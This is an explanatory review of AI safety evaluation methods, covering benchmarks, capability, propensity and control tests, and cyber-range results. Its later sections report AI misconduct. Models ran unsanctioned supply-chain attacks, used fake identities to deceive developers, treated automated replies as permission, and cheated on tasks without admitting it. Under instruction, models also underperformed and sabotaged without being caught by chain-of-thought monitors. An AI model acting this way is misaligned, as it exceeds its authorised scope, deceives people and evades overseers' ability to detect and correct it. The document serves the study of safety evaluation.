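# Reviews of AI safety evaluation methods: what is measured and where the evidence is thin

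## What a safety evaluation is, and how reviews of evaluations are made

An AI safety evaluation is a test meant to show whether an AI system could cause harm, tends to cause it, or could get past its safeguards if it tried. Developers run such tests before they release a model, and several of them have published policies that tie release or further training to the results. Government institutes and independent organisations run them too. There are now enough of these tests that researchers also publish reviews that collect and sort them and look for faults and gaps. Anyone who asks which safety properties researchers can measure will rely heavily on those reviews, so it matters how the reviewers found and classified the tests.

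### Models, agents, benchmarks and evaluations

Safety evaluations usually test a large language model. This is a neural network that has learned to continue a piece of writing by training on a very large body of text. Its developer has then trained it further to answer questions and follow instructions. People seldom use the model on its own. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes the model from the AI system, which also includes the developer's standing instructions, any databases the model can search, and the software around it.

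An agent is a system in which the model takes actions through tools over many steps. Its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and memory, passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results and prompts the model for the next step. An agent can therefore delete a file rather than only explain how to do it, as a chatbot would. Testing an agent requires a working environment as well as a list of questions, which makes it labor-intensive. Grey and Segerie note that the human comparison group alone spent more than 568 hours on one set of seven AI research tasks.

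A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. "Evaluation" is a broader term. Grey and Segerie say an evaluation needs a specific property or risk to assess, a method for gathering evidence about it, and a way to draw a conclusion from that evidence. In their example, the evaluator starts with the threat of a model that exploits security holes to gain computing power, copies itself onto other machines and evades detection. The evaluator then works out which tests would show whether a given model could do this. Benchmarks may supply part of the evidence. Grey and Segerie acknowledge that people use the two terms loosely, and that a thorough enough benchmark can count as a whole evaluation.

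Red teaming is a deliberate search for inputs or situations that make a system fail. Because a red team can change its approach whenever something looks promising, it finds failures that a fixed list of questions misses, but its findings are hard to compare with those of another red team.

### From a prompt to a score

TruthfulQA, a benchmark from 2021, consists of questions that people often get wrong because of a common misconception. One question asks whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack. A model that has learned the misconception may answer that it can, while a truthful reply would explain that "cough CPR" does not work. The tester sends each question to the model and records the reply, which a human or automatic grader marks as truthful or not. The model's score is the share of its replies that are truthful.

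It is less clear what a TruthfulQA score measures, because a model must both have a fact and report it to answer truthfully. Grey and Segerie point out that a rise in truthfulness may only mean that the model has more facts, with no change in its honesty. They also use TruthfulQA to test the ability to deceive, but concede in the same passage that it gives no direct evidence of a mismatch between a model's internal representations and its output. Readers can therefore take the same percentage as a measure of knowledge, honesty or skill at deception.

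Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the property that it is supposed to measure. Refusal rates make a good case study. A tester sends a model a few hundred harmful requests and counts how many it declines, and it is tempting to read 95% refusals as something close to 95% safe. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, object that such a rate ignores how often real users make each kind of request. They propose a correction:

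estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests that fall in the category

One exposure estimate for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, combines refusal rates from one benchmark with request frequencies from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The model refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm, which made up about 0.05% of real requests, so roughly one in every 100,000 real requests would be a self-harm request that the model answers. For hateful or toxic content, the refusal rate was 95.1% and the share of real requests was 0.14%, which gives about seven in 100,000. The estimated exposures differ by a factor of about six, although the refusal rates differ by less than three percentage points.

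The correction has its own weaknesses. It depends on real users' requests being worded much like the benchmark's, and on future conversations resembling past ones. It also leaves out severity, which Yu and colleagues treat as a separate problem. One useful answer about a weapon could matter more than thousands of insults. A model that refused every request, including harmless questions, would still get a perfect refusal rate.

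Poor construct validity can also show up when two tests of the same property disagree. Grey and Segerie describe work by Dev and Hobbhahn at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, which compared questions about power-seeking written by people with questions written by a language model. Claude 3 Haiku leaned towards power in 25% of its answers to the human-written questions and 88% of its answers to the model-written ones, so the two sets probably do not measure the same tendency. An automatic judge of question quality would not have caught the problem, because it gave the model-written questions a higher average mark (8.1) than the human-written ones (7.2).

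### Kinds of review

In a *narrative review*, an expert picks the work that seems important and explains it. This approach suits a young field where people still argue about concepts, but readers cannot tell what the author missed or left out.

A *systematic review* starts from a stated question and follows a protocol, a set of rules for searching, selecting and analysing papers, written in enough detail for another team to repeat the work. Ideally, the second team finds nearly the same papers. A *scoping review* also documents its search, but it is meant to map what research exists in a field, how much there is and of what kind. It does not usually combine the findings into a single answer.

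*Meta-analysis* is a statistical technique for pooling studies that measured the same quantity, such as twenty trials of one drug, into one estimate with a margin of error. Researchers usually apply it to the results of a systematic review. Results from AI safety tests can rarely be pooled this way, because the tests measure different things and the models under test change within months. One benchmark counts refusals, for example, while another counts harmful actions that an agent took through its tools. Reviews in this field mostly count and classify instead, so their findings depend heavily on the search and the categories used.

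### A protocol, step by step

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) follows Kitchenham and Charters's guidelines for systematic reviews and documents each step. It begins with two questions: which risks does AI safety research address across the life of an AI system, from design to decommissioning, and what remedies does the research propose?

The reviewers searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases that index mainly peer-reviewed work. A paper had to contain a term for AI or machine learning in its title, abstract or keywords, plus a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", plus a term linked to some stage of a system's life. The search closed on November 1, 2023 and returned 2,666 papers after duplicates were removed. The reviewers then used snowball sampling, following citations outwards from 11 influential papers, and found another 117.

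The reviewers then screened titles and abstracts before reading full texts. They excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, papers whose stated motivation did not include a need for safe AI, and papers too specific to one application to offer general lessons. This left 383 papers.

The last step is coding, which means assigning each paper to categories so that the reviewers can count them. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh coded inductively, collecting keywords as they read, merging them along the way, and sorting the papers into types of risk and method at the end. The largest group concerned noise and outliers in data. They conclude that AI safety is a much broader field than the recent focus on existential risk suggests.

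The protocol is explicit enough for a reader to see how far the method may have shaped the result, and it probably did to some extent. A search of machine-learning papers for "robust" returns many about noisy data. The databases leave out preprints, company research and forums such as LessWrong, where much of the writing on existential risk appears. The paper lists these omissions, and snowballing recovers only some of the missing work. I think its claim about breadth holds for peer-reviewed work up to late 2023, but it is weaker as a claim about the proportions of the field as a whole.

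They also concede that adding their own keywords introduces some annotator bias, but argue that its effect should be minimal across 383 papers. A large sample helps with random errors, which tend to cancel out, but it doesn't reduce bias, because a reader who habitually files borderline papers under one heading will do so throughout the sample.

The standard safeguard is to have at least two people code the same items independently and to publish how well they agreed. Raw agreement flatters the coders when one category dominates, so reviewers often use Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

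κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers sort 100 benchmarks into "tests a known risk" and "tests something else". Each puts 80 in the first group, and they agree on 84 of the 100. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, so κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 84% agreement is middling here. Uneven categories raise the agreement expected by chance, and Yu and colleagues put 170 of their 210 benchmarks into a single category. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh report neither an agreement figure nor the number of people who coded each paper in their method section.

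### Careful screening, provisional categories

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviews how academic writers characterise large-scale threats from AI to whole societies or economies. The reviewers tested two sets of search terms on samples from three databases before choosing one. In these samples, 13.4% of the results from the first set were relevant, compared with 24.8% from the second. This was a sensible check, but it could not show which relevant papers both searches missed.

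The chosen search found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened every title and abstract and settled their disagreements by discussion. They then checked the 112 documents that passed this screening in detail and kept 86.

The categories have a weaker basis than the selection of papers, which deserves some trust. Uuk and colleagues drew their 13 types of systemic risk and 50 sources of risk from what they call a rapid review of those 86 documents. Thorough coding is still under way, so the number 13 is provisional. They also state that they take no position on how plausible any of the risks is, and their list doesn't show whether a test exists for any of them.

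### Is "Safety by Measurement" a systematic review?

Grey and Segerie subtitle their paper "A Systematic Literature Review of AI Safety Evaluation Methods", but it has no method section and, in about 75 pages, names no database, search terms, cut-off date, inclusion rules or coding procedure. They wrote it as a chapter of a textbook, the *AI Safety Atlas*, and say that its lists of benchmarks and techniques are not exhaustive. By the usual definitions this is a narrative review, although it sorts its material systematically by the property under test, the technique and the surrounding decision rules.

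Much of the paper is unaffected by this. A definition can be useful however it was chosen, and readers can check the account of a single experiment against the original. Claims about how common something is are less secure. Grey and Segerie write, for instance, that the vast majority of evaluations examine only a model's behaviour and not its internal workings. That may well be true, but they did not count evaluations, so the claim is an informed impression. Gaps are also hard to interpret. If the paper describes no test for some risk, readers cannot tell whether no such test existed in early 2025 or Grey and Segerie did not include it.

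Two newer reviews do count. Yu and colleagues describe theirs as a scoping review. They include benchmarks that fit a stated definition of AI safety and publish their coding results so that others can recheck individual decisions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers a narrower field. It combined keyword search with citation tracing from three seed papers and a manual search of the proceedings of five conferences. To be included, a benchmark had to test agents that can use tools, run code or interact with an environment. It also had to measure safety, security or alignment explicitly and provide enough data, code or detail for others to repeat it. The first author alone made the initial classification, reading the full papers and applying a fixed rubric.

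| Review | Date | What the authors collected | Items | Search and selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uuk and colleagues | November 2024 | Academic documents on systemic risks from AI | 86 | Protocol stated; three independent screeners |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | February 2025 | Mainly peer-reviewed papers on AI safety | 383 | Protocol stated; database search plus snowballing |
| Grey and Segerie | May 2025 | Evaluation methods, benchmarks and company frameworks | No count | No protocol stated |
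| Yu and colleagues | January 2026 | AI safety benchmarks | 210 | Scoping review; selection by a stated definition of AI safety |
| *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* | May 2026 | Safety benchmarks for agents | 40 | Protocol stated; keywords, citation tracing and conference proceedings |

The item counts can't be compared because two of the reviews count papers or other documents about risks and remedies, while two count benchmarks. Only the benchmark reviews can be used to estimate what percentage of tests have a given feature, and only for the kinds of tests they searched for.

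### What a review of tests can establish

A good review can show which tests exist, how they were built, and which weaknesses many of them share. But reviewers rely on published work, and some tests are kept private so that their questions don't leak into training data or help criminals. Grey and Segerie mention a private set of 115 harmful queries about fraud, identity theft and illegal access to computers, which appears in a joint report by the US and UK AI Safety Institutes. The absence of published tests for something is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that nobody is testing for it.

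A review of tests cannot establish how safe a particular system is. That is the purpose of a safety case, which Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define as a documented, structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context of operation. Its three layers, from top to bottom, are a claim, such as that a model cannot carry out a certain kind of attack; an argument for why the evidence supports that claim; and the evidence itself, such as test results.

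The writer of a safety case can learn from a review which tests are available and which have known defects. The review cannot supply the claim or the argument, because both depend on the particular system, including who uses it, with what tools, and behind what safeguards. Even a sound safety case can go out of date without warning. Many AI applications run on a language model that another company maintains, and Lee and colleagues point out that the company may update the model outside the control of the people who wrote the case.

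## What is measured: capabilities, propensities and control

A developer's main claim in a safety case might be that its model cannot carry out some kind of attack, that the model would not do so unless someone asked, or that safeguards would stop it if it tried. These claims need different evidence. Grey and Segerie divide safety evaluations in a similar way, into tests of capability, propensity and control. They present the categories as an aid to clear thinking and concede that real tests often fall into more than one.

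### The three properties and their test conditions

A *capability* is what a system can do when evaluators try hard to bring it out. Evaluators call this effort elicitation, and it may involve better tools, clearer instructions, more attempts or extra training. They elicit dangerous capabilities as fully as they can, because a weaker effort would understate what a determined criminal could get from the same model. Grey and Segerie note that tests of ordinary abilities often use only as much elicitation as the system will get in practice.

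A *propensity* is what a system tends to do when it has several options. To measure it, evaluators leave the model in its default state and give it a choice, so there may be no task to pass or fail. Grey and Segerie give the example of a system that can write malicious code but does so only when explicitly asked. A coding test would show that the system can write such code, but not that it does so only on request.

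Researchers also call propensity tests alignment evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one on four models from 2025. Each model worked as a research assistant in a simulated AI laboratory, and the evaluators looked at whether it would sabotage safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*).

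A *control evaluation* tests whether safeguards would hold if the AI system worked against them. The safeguards might be a barrier between the system and the internet, a monitor that reads its actions, or an emergency shutdown procedure. Grey and Segerie place these tests at the intersection of capability and propensity evaluations, because evaluators assume the system has both the strongest abilities and the worst inclinations. The evaluators don't need to show that it has those inclinations.

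| Property | Question | Test conditions | What a result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the system do? | For dangerous abilities, the strongest elicitation available | A success shows that the ability exists; a failure suggests a limit, if elicitation was strong enough |
| Propensity | What does the system tend to do? | Default behaviour with several options open | How often the behaviour occurs in situations like those tested |
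| Control | Would safeguards hold against the system itself? | Strongest abilities and worst inclinations | Whether these safeguards contain this system, and why |

Tests of safeguards against human misuse have no obvious place in this scheme. When a user tricks a chatbot into giving harmful help, the user is the adversary, and Grey and Segerie explicitly exclude such misuse from control evaluation. Their discussion of propensity mentions that safety-trained models refuse harmful requests until someone works around the refusal, but the concept of propensity doesn't apply to the filters outside the model that also protect a product. This gap matters because developers devote a good deal of their testing to these defences.

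### The dangerous capabilities

Grey and Segerie take their list of dangerous capabilities from a 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues on testing models for extreme risks. It has nine entries:

- Cyber-offence: finding weaknesses in hardware, software or data and writing code that exploits them.
- Deception: the skills needed to deceive people, such as constructing a believable falsehood, predicting its effect and keeping track of what to withhold.
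- Persuasion and manipulation: shaping people's beliefs, even towards false ones, and getting them to do things they would not otherwise do.
- Political strategy: the social modelling and planning that an actor needs to gain and use political influence.
- Weapons acquisition and development: gaining access to existing weapons or contributing to new ones.
- Long-horizon planning: making plans with many dependent steps that unfold over a long time, in many domains.
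- AI development: building new AI systems, or adapting existing ones so that they do better on tasks relevant to extreme risks.
- Situational awareness: distinguishing training, testing and real use, and having knowledge of itself and its surroundings, such as which company trained it.
- Self-proliferation: breaking out of its local environment and exploiting the limits of the systems that monitor it.

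Customers pay for some of these abilities, such as planning a week of programming work, so a high score on long-horizon planning isn't by itself a reason to withhold a model. Combinations of abilities are more worrying. Grey and Segerie point out that a model with both situational awareness and skill at deception could behave one way under test and another in use. Nine separate scores would not show whether a model can combine two of the abilities. Grey and Segerie also warn that the list may favour capabilities that people already understand.

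### The propensities

Grey and Segerie name eight propensities that evaluators might want to test:

- Toxicity: producing offensive, harmful or otherwise inappropriate content.
- Bias or discrimination: producing unfair or prejudiced outputs about certain groups or individuals.
- Honesty: answering with what the model holds to be true, at its actual level of certainty.
- Truthfulness: producing outputs that are true.
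- Sycophancy: telling users what they seem to want to hear in place of what the model holds to be true.
- Deception: intentionally producing misleading or false output.
- Corrigibility: accepting feedback and correction from people.
- Power-seeking: seeking a high level of control over its environment.

Deception appears on both lists, as the capability to construct a lie that works and as the propensity to lie. A model could have either without the other. For example, a model that lies often but clumsily would do badly on the capability test and still be untrustworthy.

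Six of the eight propensities mainly concern what a model says, and only corrigibility and power-seeking mainly concern what it does. This is natural for a list written when most people used models as chatbots. No entry directly covers an agent's tendency to stay within its assigned task, although much of the evidence from 2026 is about that.

Grey and Segerie also expect propensities to change as models become more capable. A slight tendency to seek power might look harmless in a weak system, which has few ways to act on it, but could become a problem in a system that plans well. Evaluators therefore need to repeat propensity tests when a model improves, even if earlier results were reassuring.

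### Truthfulness, honesty, hallucination, deception and scheming

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot how long she has to return a coat. The correct answer is 30 days, and the chatbot replies "14 days". The reply is untruthful whatever the reason for it.

If the shop's records wrongly list 14 days, the chatbot was honest, because it reported what was in them. If no source gave a figure and the chatbot produced "14" because it sounded plausible, researchers would call the reply a hallucination. A hallucination isn't necessarily a lie, but stating an invented figure without qualification still doesn't meet Grey and Segerie's definition of honesty, which includes expressing the right degree of certainty.

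A chatbot deceives a customer if its records list a 30-day refund period but it tells her 14 days so that she will give up on her refund. Telling her "Most customers return their coats within 14 days" could have the same effect, even if it were true. A chatbot can even be dishonest while giving the correct refund period, if its records are wrong and it picks the correct number by accident while trying to mislead her.

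Scheming is a broader pattern, which Grey and Segerie count among the dangerous propensities. Researchers generally use the word for a model that hides aims conflicting with its developer's and behaves well for as long as that serves those aims. One wrong reply about a coat could not establish scheming, and a scheming chatbot might give every customer the correct answer while anyone was checking.

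When a model answers a customer's question about a shop's returns policy, a tester needs only the policy to check whether the answer is true. To judge whether the answer is honest, the tester must also find out what information the model had. Showing deception requires evidence about purpose, and showing scheming requires evidence from many situations, including some in which the model has no reason to suspect a test. Most automatic grading checks only whether the answer is true.

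### One concern through three kinds of test: cyber attack

AISI tests offensive cyber capability partly with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a target system to retrieve hidden text. It also uses a cyber range called "The Last Ones" to test whether a model can combine the skills that these exercises test separately. The range simulates a company network and divides an attack on it into 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that the whole sequence would take human experts 20 hours.

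In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The evaluators explicitly told the model to attack and gave it network access. Performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt (tokens are short chunks of text, the usual measure of how much work a model does).

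AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. The test range had no human defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms, so the result did not show whether it could attack a well-defended network.

Mythos Preview also failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial control equipment. AISI points out that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range. The failure is therefore weak evidence about its skill at attacking industrial systems. Incomplete multi-stage tests often leave this kind of doubt, because the model never reaches the later stages.

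AISI then built a harder range, "Zero Energy", with stronger defences and no deliberately planted route through them. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Two OpenAI models had solved it by early December. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in every attempt it completed. The slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

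Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the conditions that made the test easier than a real attack. The models ran with their safeguards disabled, nobody was defending the network, one standard Windows protection was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But AISI also said that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could improve the results. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so a richer attacker could spend much more.

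Grey and Segerie write that tests of dangerous capabilities provide upper bounds on risk, whereas AISI, as Engadget reports, described its Zero Energy results as showing the models' minimum capabilities. AISI's description is safer because a success proves that the model can do at least this much, while an upper bound assumes that nobody else could get more out of it. Grey and Segerie accept that a test can never definitively prove that a capability is absent, so their "upper bound" is best read as an estimate that depends on how well the testers elicited the model's capabilities.

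#### From ability to inclination

In the capability tests above, the models were told to attack. AISI's propensity test measured whether models would attack targets that nobody had asked them to touch. AISI published the results on September 28, 2026, as "GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations". Supply-chain attackers tamper with software that their real targets rely on, instead of breaking into each target directly.

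The models worked on a security task in a simulation where other software was out of scope. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on that software in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-6 Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. AISI then tightened the instructions to permit only a list of local systems as targets, but the model still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

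GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before crossing a limit, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when its own written reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. It would therefore rank as the most cautious of the three models by requests for permission, but the least cautious by completed attacks.

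AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI normally uses to block this kind of activity. The 29.2% therefore describes the model's behaviour in this scenario and doesn't estimate how often users of the public product will encounter such attacks. AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation, meaning that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs that its surroundings were artificial. Such awareness need not excuse the behaviour. Anthropic examined an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation while acting on the real internet. When the researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, the model still took offensive actions.

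#### From inclination to containment

A control evaluation of the same risk would assume that a model with the skill seen on Zero Energy will try to attack, and test whether the surrounding safeguards prevent or detect the harm. AISI's propensity result makes this evaluation more pressing but doesn't show whether they would, because it came from a test that ran without one of the main safeguards.

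Grey and Segerie give three reasons why a system might fail to get past its safeguards. A hard barrier may make the action impossible, as when the computer has no connection to the outside world. A monitor may catch the attempt. Or the system may lack the skill to evade even weak safeguards.

Why a model passes affects how long the result remains useful. A pass that depends on the model's lack of skill may not hold for the next model, and Grey and Segerie suggest using the time until then to build better detection. They also suggest that a model that fails for lack of ability may need less monitoring than one that makes sophisticated attempts and gets caught. That seems reasonable for the model tested, but it becomes risky if the developer applies the lighter monitoring to a successor without repeating the test.

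### Where the classes run together

A truthfulness score mixes knowledge with honesty, as the TruthfulQA example showed, and a little arithmetic shows how badly the mixture can mislead. Suppose that a model gives a true answer only when it has the relevant fact and reports it honestly. Then, roughly:

truthful answers = share of facts the model has × share of those facts it reports honestly

A developer could train a less honest model and publish a higher truthfulness score. For example, a model that has the facts for 60% of the questions and reports them honestly 95% of the time scores 57%. A model that has the facts for 90% of the questions but reports them honestly only 70% of the time scores 63%, even though it is six times as likely to misreport a fact it has.

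One remedy is to first test which questions each model answers correctly in a neutral setting, where it has no reason to mislead, and then grade honesty only on those questions. This is better than a single percentage, but it assumes that the model answers honestly in the neutral setting.

Cheating creates the opposite problem, because a tendency interferes with the measurement of an ability. Grey and Segerie mention an agent built on OpenAI's o1 model that cheated on an AI research task instead of solving the problem properly. That run couldn't show whether the agent had the ability the task was meant to test. Evaluators who accept the answer may credit the model with a skill it lacks, but scoring the run as a failure may be equally wrong, since the model might have been able to solve the problem without cheating.

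Cheating is common enough to affect published results. AISI defines it as pursuing a goal through unintended or unauthorised means, and found that every model it tested for this behaviour attempted it. In cyber exercises, the rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when AISI asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning, so evaluators can't correct the scores just by questioning the models afterwards. By counting the attempts, however, AISI also got evidence about propensity from its capability tests.

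The supply-chain figures are also confounded, because they count completed attacks, and a model needs both the inclination to start an attack and the skill to finish it. Two models that each started an attack in 30% of runs would produce almost exactly the observed gap if one finished 97% of its attacks and the other finished 21%. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy and GPT-5.6 Sol did not, so Astra is clearly the better attacker, and skill may explain part of the gap.

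Greater capability probably doesn't explain all of the difference between the models. Help Net Security quotes AISI as finding that GPT-6 Astra conducted unsanctioned attack activities at a higher rate than the older models, and didn't just complete more attacks. But GPT-5.5's zero completed attacks could reflect either restraint or a lack of the skill needed to complete one. A cleaner measure of propensity would be how often each model took the first clearly forbidden step.

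### A formal model of propensity

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, try to separate propensity from capability mathematically. They object that most propensity tests reduce behaviour to one average, such as the percentage of biased answers, and that this average changes with the mix of situations in the test. Many tests also fail to distinguish a model that is unwilling from one that is unable.

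Their starting point is item response theory, the statistical method behind many school and aptitude tests. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, both on the same scale. A common version predicts the chance of success as:

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The chance of success never falls as ability (θ) rises, and it is 50% when ability equals difficulty (b). The discrimination (a) sets how sharply the chance rises as ability passes difficulty.

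Propensities often don't work that way, because a model can have too much of a tendency as well as too little. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A reckless model may choose the $500 gamble, and an overcautious one may take the certain $10. Each question therefore has an "ideal band" of risk aversion, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and the formula needs one factor for each side:

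P = A × σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ))

The constants A and a′ fix a flaw in the simple product, whose peak falls below 100% and gets lower as the band narrows. Fewer models should get the question right when the band is narrow, but a model in the middle of the band should still get it right. If r is half the width of the band, the corrections are a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1, which steepens the sides of a narrow band, and A = 1 / σ(a′r)², which raises the peak to 100%.

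In the paper's illustration, the band for the gambling question runs from −3 to 1 on a scale where positive numbers mean avoiding risk. Its midpoint is −1 and r is 2. When a = 1, a′ is about 1.65 and A is about 1.08. A model at the midpoint succeeds every time, one at the upper limit about 54% of the time, and one at 3 about 4% of the time. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the second factor disappears and the formula becomes the ordinary one for ability, so capability is the special case with no upper limit.

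The idea suits several safety properties better than a simple percentage does. For example, a model is easy to hijack if it accepts any correction from anyone, and hard to fix if it accepts none.

#### The experiment

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on subjects one doesn't know about. They wrote about 250 easy multiple-choice questions for each propensity, so that lack of ability would seldom cause a wrong answer. GPT-4.1 used a rubric to assign each question its ideal band. The researchers then calculated the value of θ that made each model's pattern of right and wrong answers most likely.

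The study tested twelve models under eight conditions. In seven conditions, written instructions set how far the model should lean towards either end of the propensity scale, from −3 to +3. The eighth had no instructions. If the method works, the measured propensity should follow the instructed one.

It mostly did, with a correlation between the two of at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. The results for introversion were much less reliable. Only four of the twelve models reached 0.9, and one had a correlation of just 0.12. The method also detected differences between models that had received no instructions. Llama 3.2, for example, scored −2.79 for risk, which indicates a strong propensity to take it.

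Shifting a model's tendencies by a known amount is a sensible way to check a measuring instrument. But this tests the instrument only on tendencies that the researchers had asked for and the models had no incentive to hide. The hard cases in safety are tendencies that nobody requested. The method also relies on GPT-4.1 to place every band correctly, so a systematic error in how it applies the rubric would shift the scores of all the models.

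#### Did propensity improve prediction?

Researchers trained a statistical predictor of whether a given model would answer a given question correctly. They used 360 questions, half of them impossible to answer from the text supplied, because a model's willingness to overreach, or ultracrepidarianism, should matter there. One version of the predictor received 18 ratings of the abilities each question demanded, and another also received a rating for ultracrepidarianism.

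The predictors were scored by AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. With ability ratings alone, the average AUROC was between 0.670 and 0.686, depending on how the models were instructed. Adding the propensity rating raised it to between 0.689 and 0.703, a gain of just under 0.02.

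Individual results changed by as much as the average gain, and not always in the expected direction. For GPT-4o without any push, the score fell from 0.654 to 0.642 when the researchers added the relevant propensity, then rose to 0.674 when they added the other three, including the preference for red or blue. Colour preference should be irrelevant to these questions, so some of the change is probably noise.

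A further trial used six existing tests that were not designed around propensities, including questions from the SAT and the LSAT, the American entrance exams for college and law school. When the predictor had already seen questions from the same tests, propensity ratings added 0.0015, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. When it predicted results on a test it had never seen, they added 0.019 and helped for ten of the twelve models. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0068 for this gain, meaning that a gain this large would be rare if propensity ratings had no effect. The twelve models come from only four families and all faced the same six tests, so their results aren't fully independent and the p-value probably overstates the strength of the evidence.

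The predictor received ratings of which tendencies each question calls for, but not the models' own measured propensities. The trial therefore shows that knowing these ratings improves prediction slightly. It is less direct evidence that a propensity score from one test would predict a model's behavior elsewhere, which is what a safety evaluator would want. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more for agents working on long tasks with other people, but they leave that to future work.

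### Uneven development since 2025

Control seems to have been the least developed of the three classes in 2025, judging by how much Grey and Segerie wrote about each in their review. They spent about 15 pages on tests of dangerous capabilities, seven on propensities and six on control. Page counts are a crude measure, but the order is plausible. The work they cite as the basis for control evaluation dates only from December 2023, while researchers had been testing models' abilities for decades.

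One developer's release report now includes all three kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model's cyber capability as Critical, the first time an OpenAI model has reached this level under the company's own policy. It also presents new propensity tests, including a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

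OpenAI concludes that GPT-6 Astra is the better aligned of the two models, but AISI found it more than four times as likely as the other model to complete an attack that nobody had requested. Both findings could be correct, because most internal coding tasks give a model little opportunity for a cyber attack, whereas AISI built its simulation around one. A more skilled model might also make fewer careless mistakes in everyday work and complete more attacks in the rare cases where it starts one. A buyer who wants an office assistant and a government worried about cyber attacks could reasonably weigh the two results differently, but neither can assume that the model is better aligned in all settings.

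Six days after publication, OpenAI revised its account of these tests to explain which ones it had built after training. This matters because a model may do well on a propensity test because its training included similar situations. In the revised text, OpenAI also states that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

The control results are less favourable to the new model. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. When testers instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade this monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed certain sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that these findings come mainly from tests with such instructions. They don't show that the model is inclined to evade monitoring, but testers assume that inclination from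 the start in a control evaluation.

In July 2026, AISI also published early lessons from testing the monitors that leading AI companies use internally. Grey and Segerie argued in 2025 that models lacked the planning ability to evade many layers of checks at once. OpenAI's results concern one layer, so they don't refute this argument, but a developer that relies on it now needs fresh evidence for each new model.

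## How it is measured: behaviour, internal states and decision rules

In nearly all the tests described so far, evaluators gave a model a task and watched what it did. Grey and Segerie call these methods behavioural and contrast them with internal techniques, which examine the computation inside the network. The reasoning that many models write out before they act falls between the two, because it is part of the output but testers read it for clues about the computation.

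### Bringing out what a model can do

The simplest behavioural test records a model's reply to a prompt, and it often understates the model's ability. Asking the model to reason step by step reduces this problem. Grey and Segerie give the example of a model that has learned separately that A leads to B and that B leads to C. It may fail to connect A with C when asked directly, but succeed if it writes out the step in between.

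#### Repeated sampling

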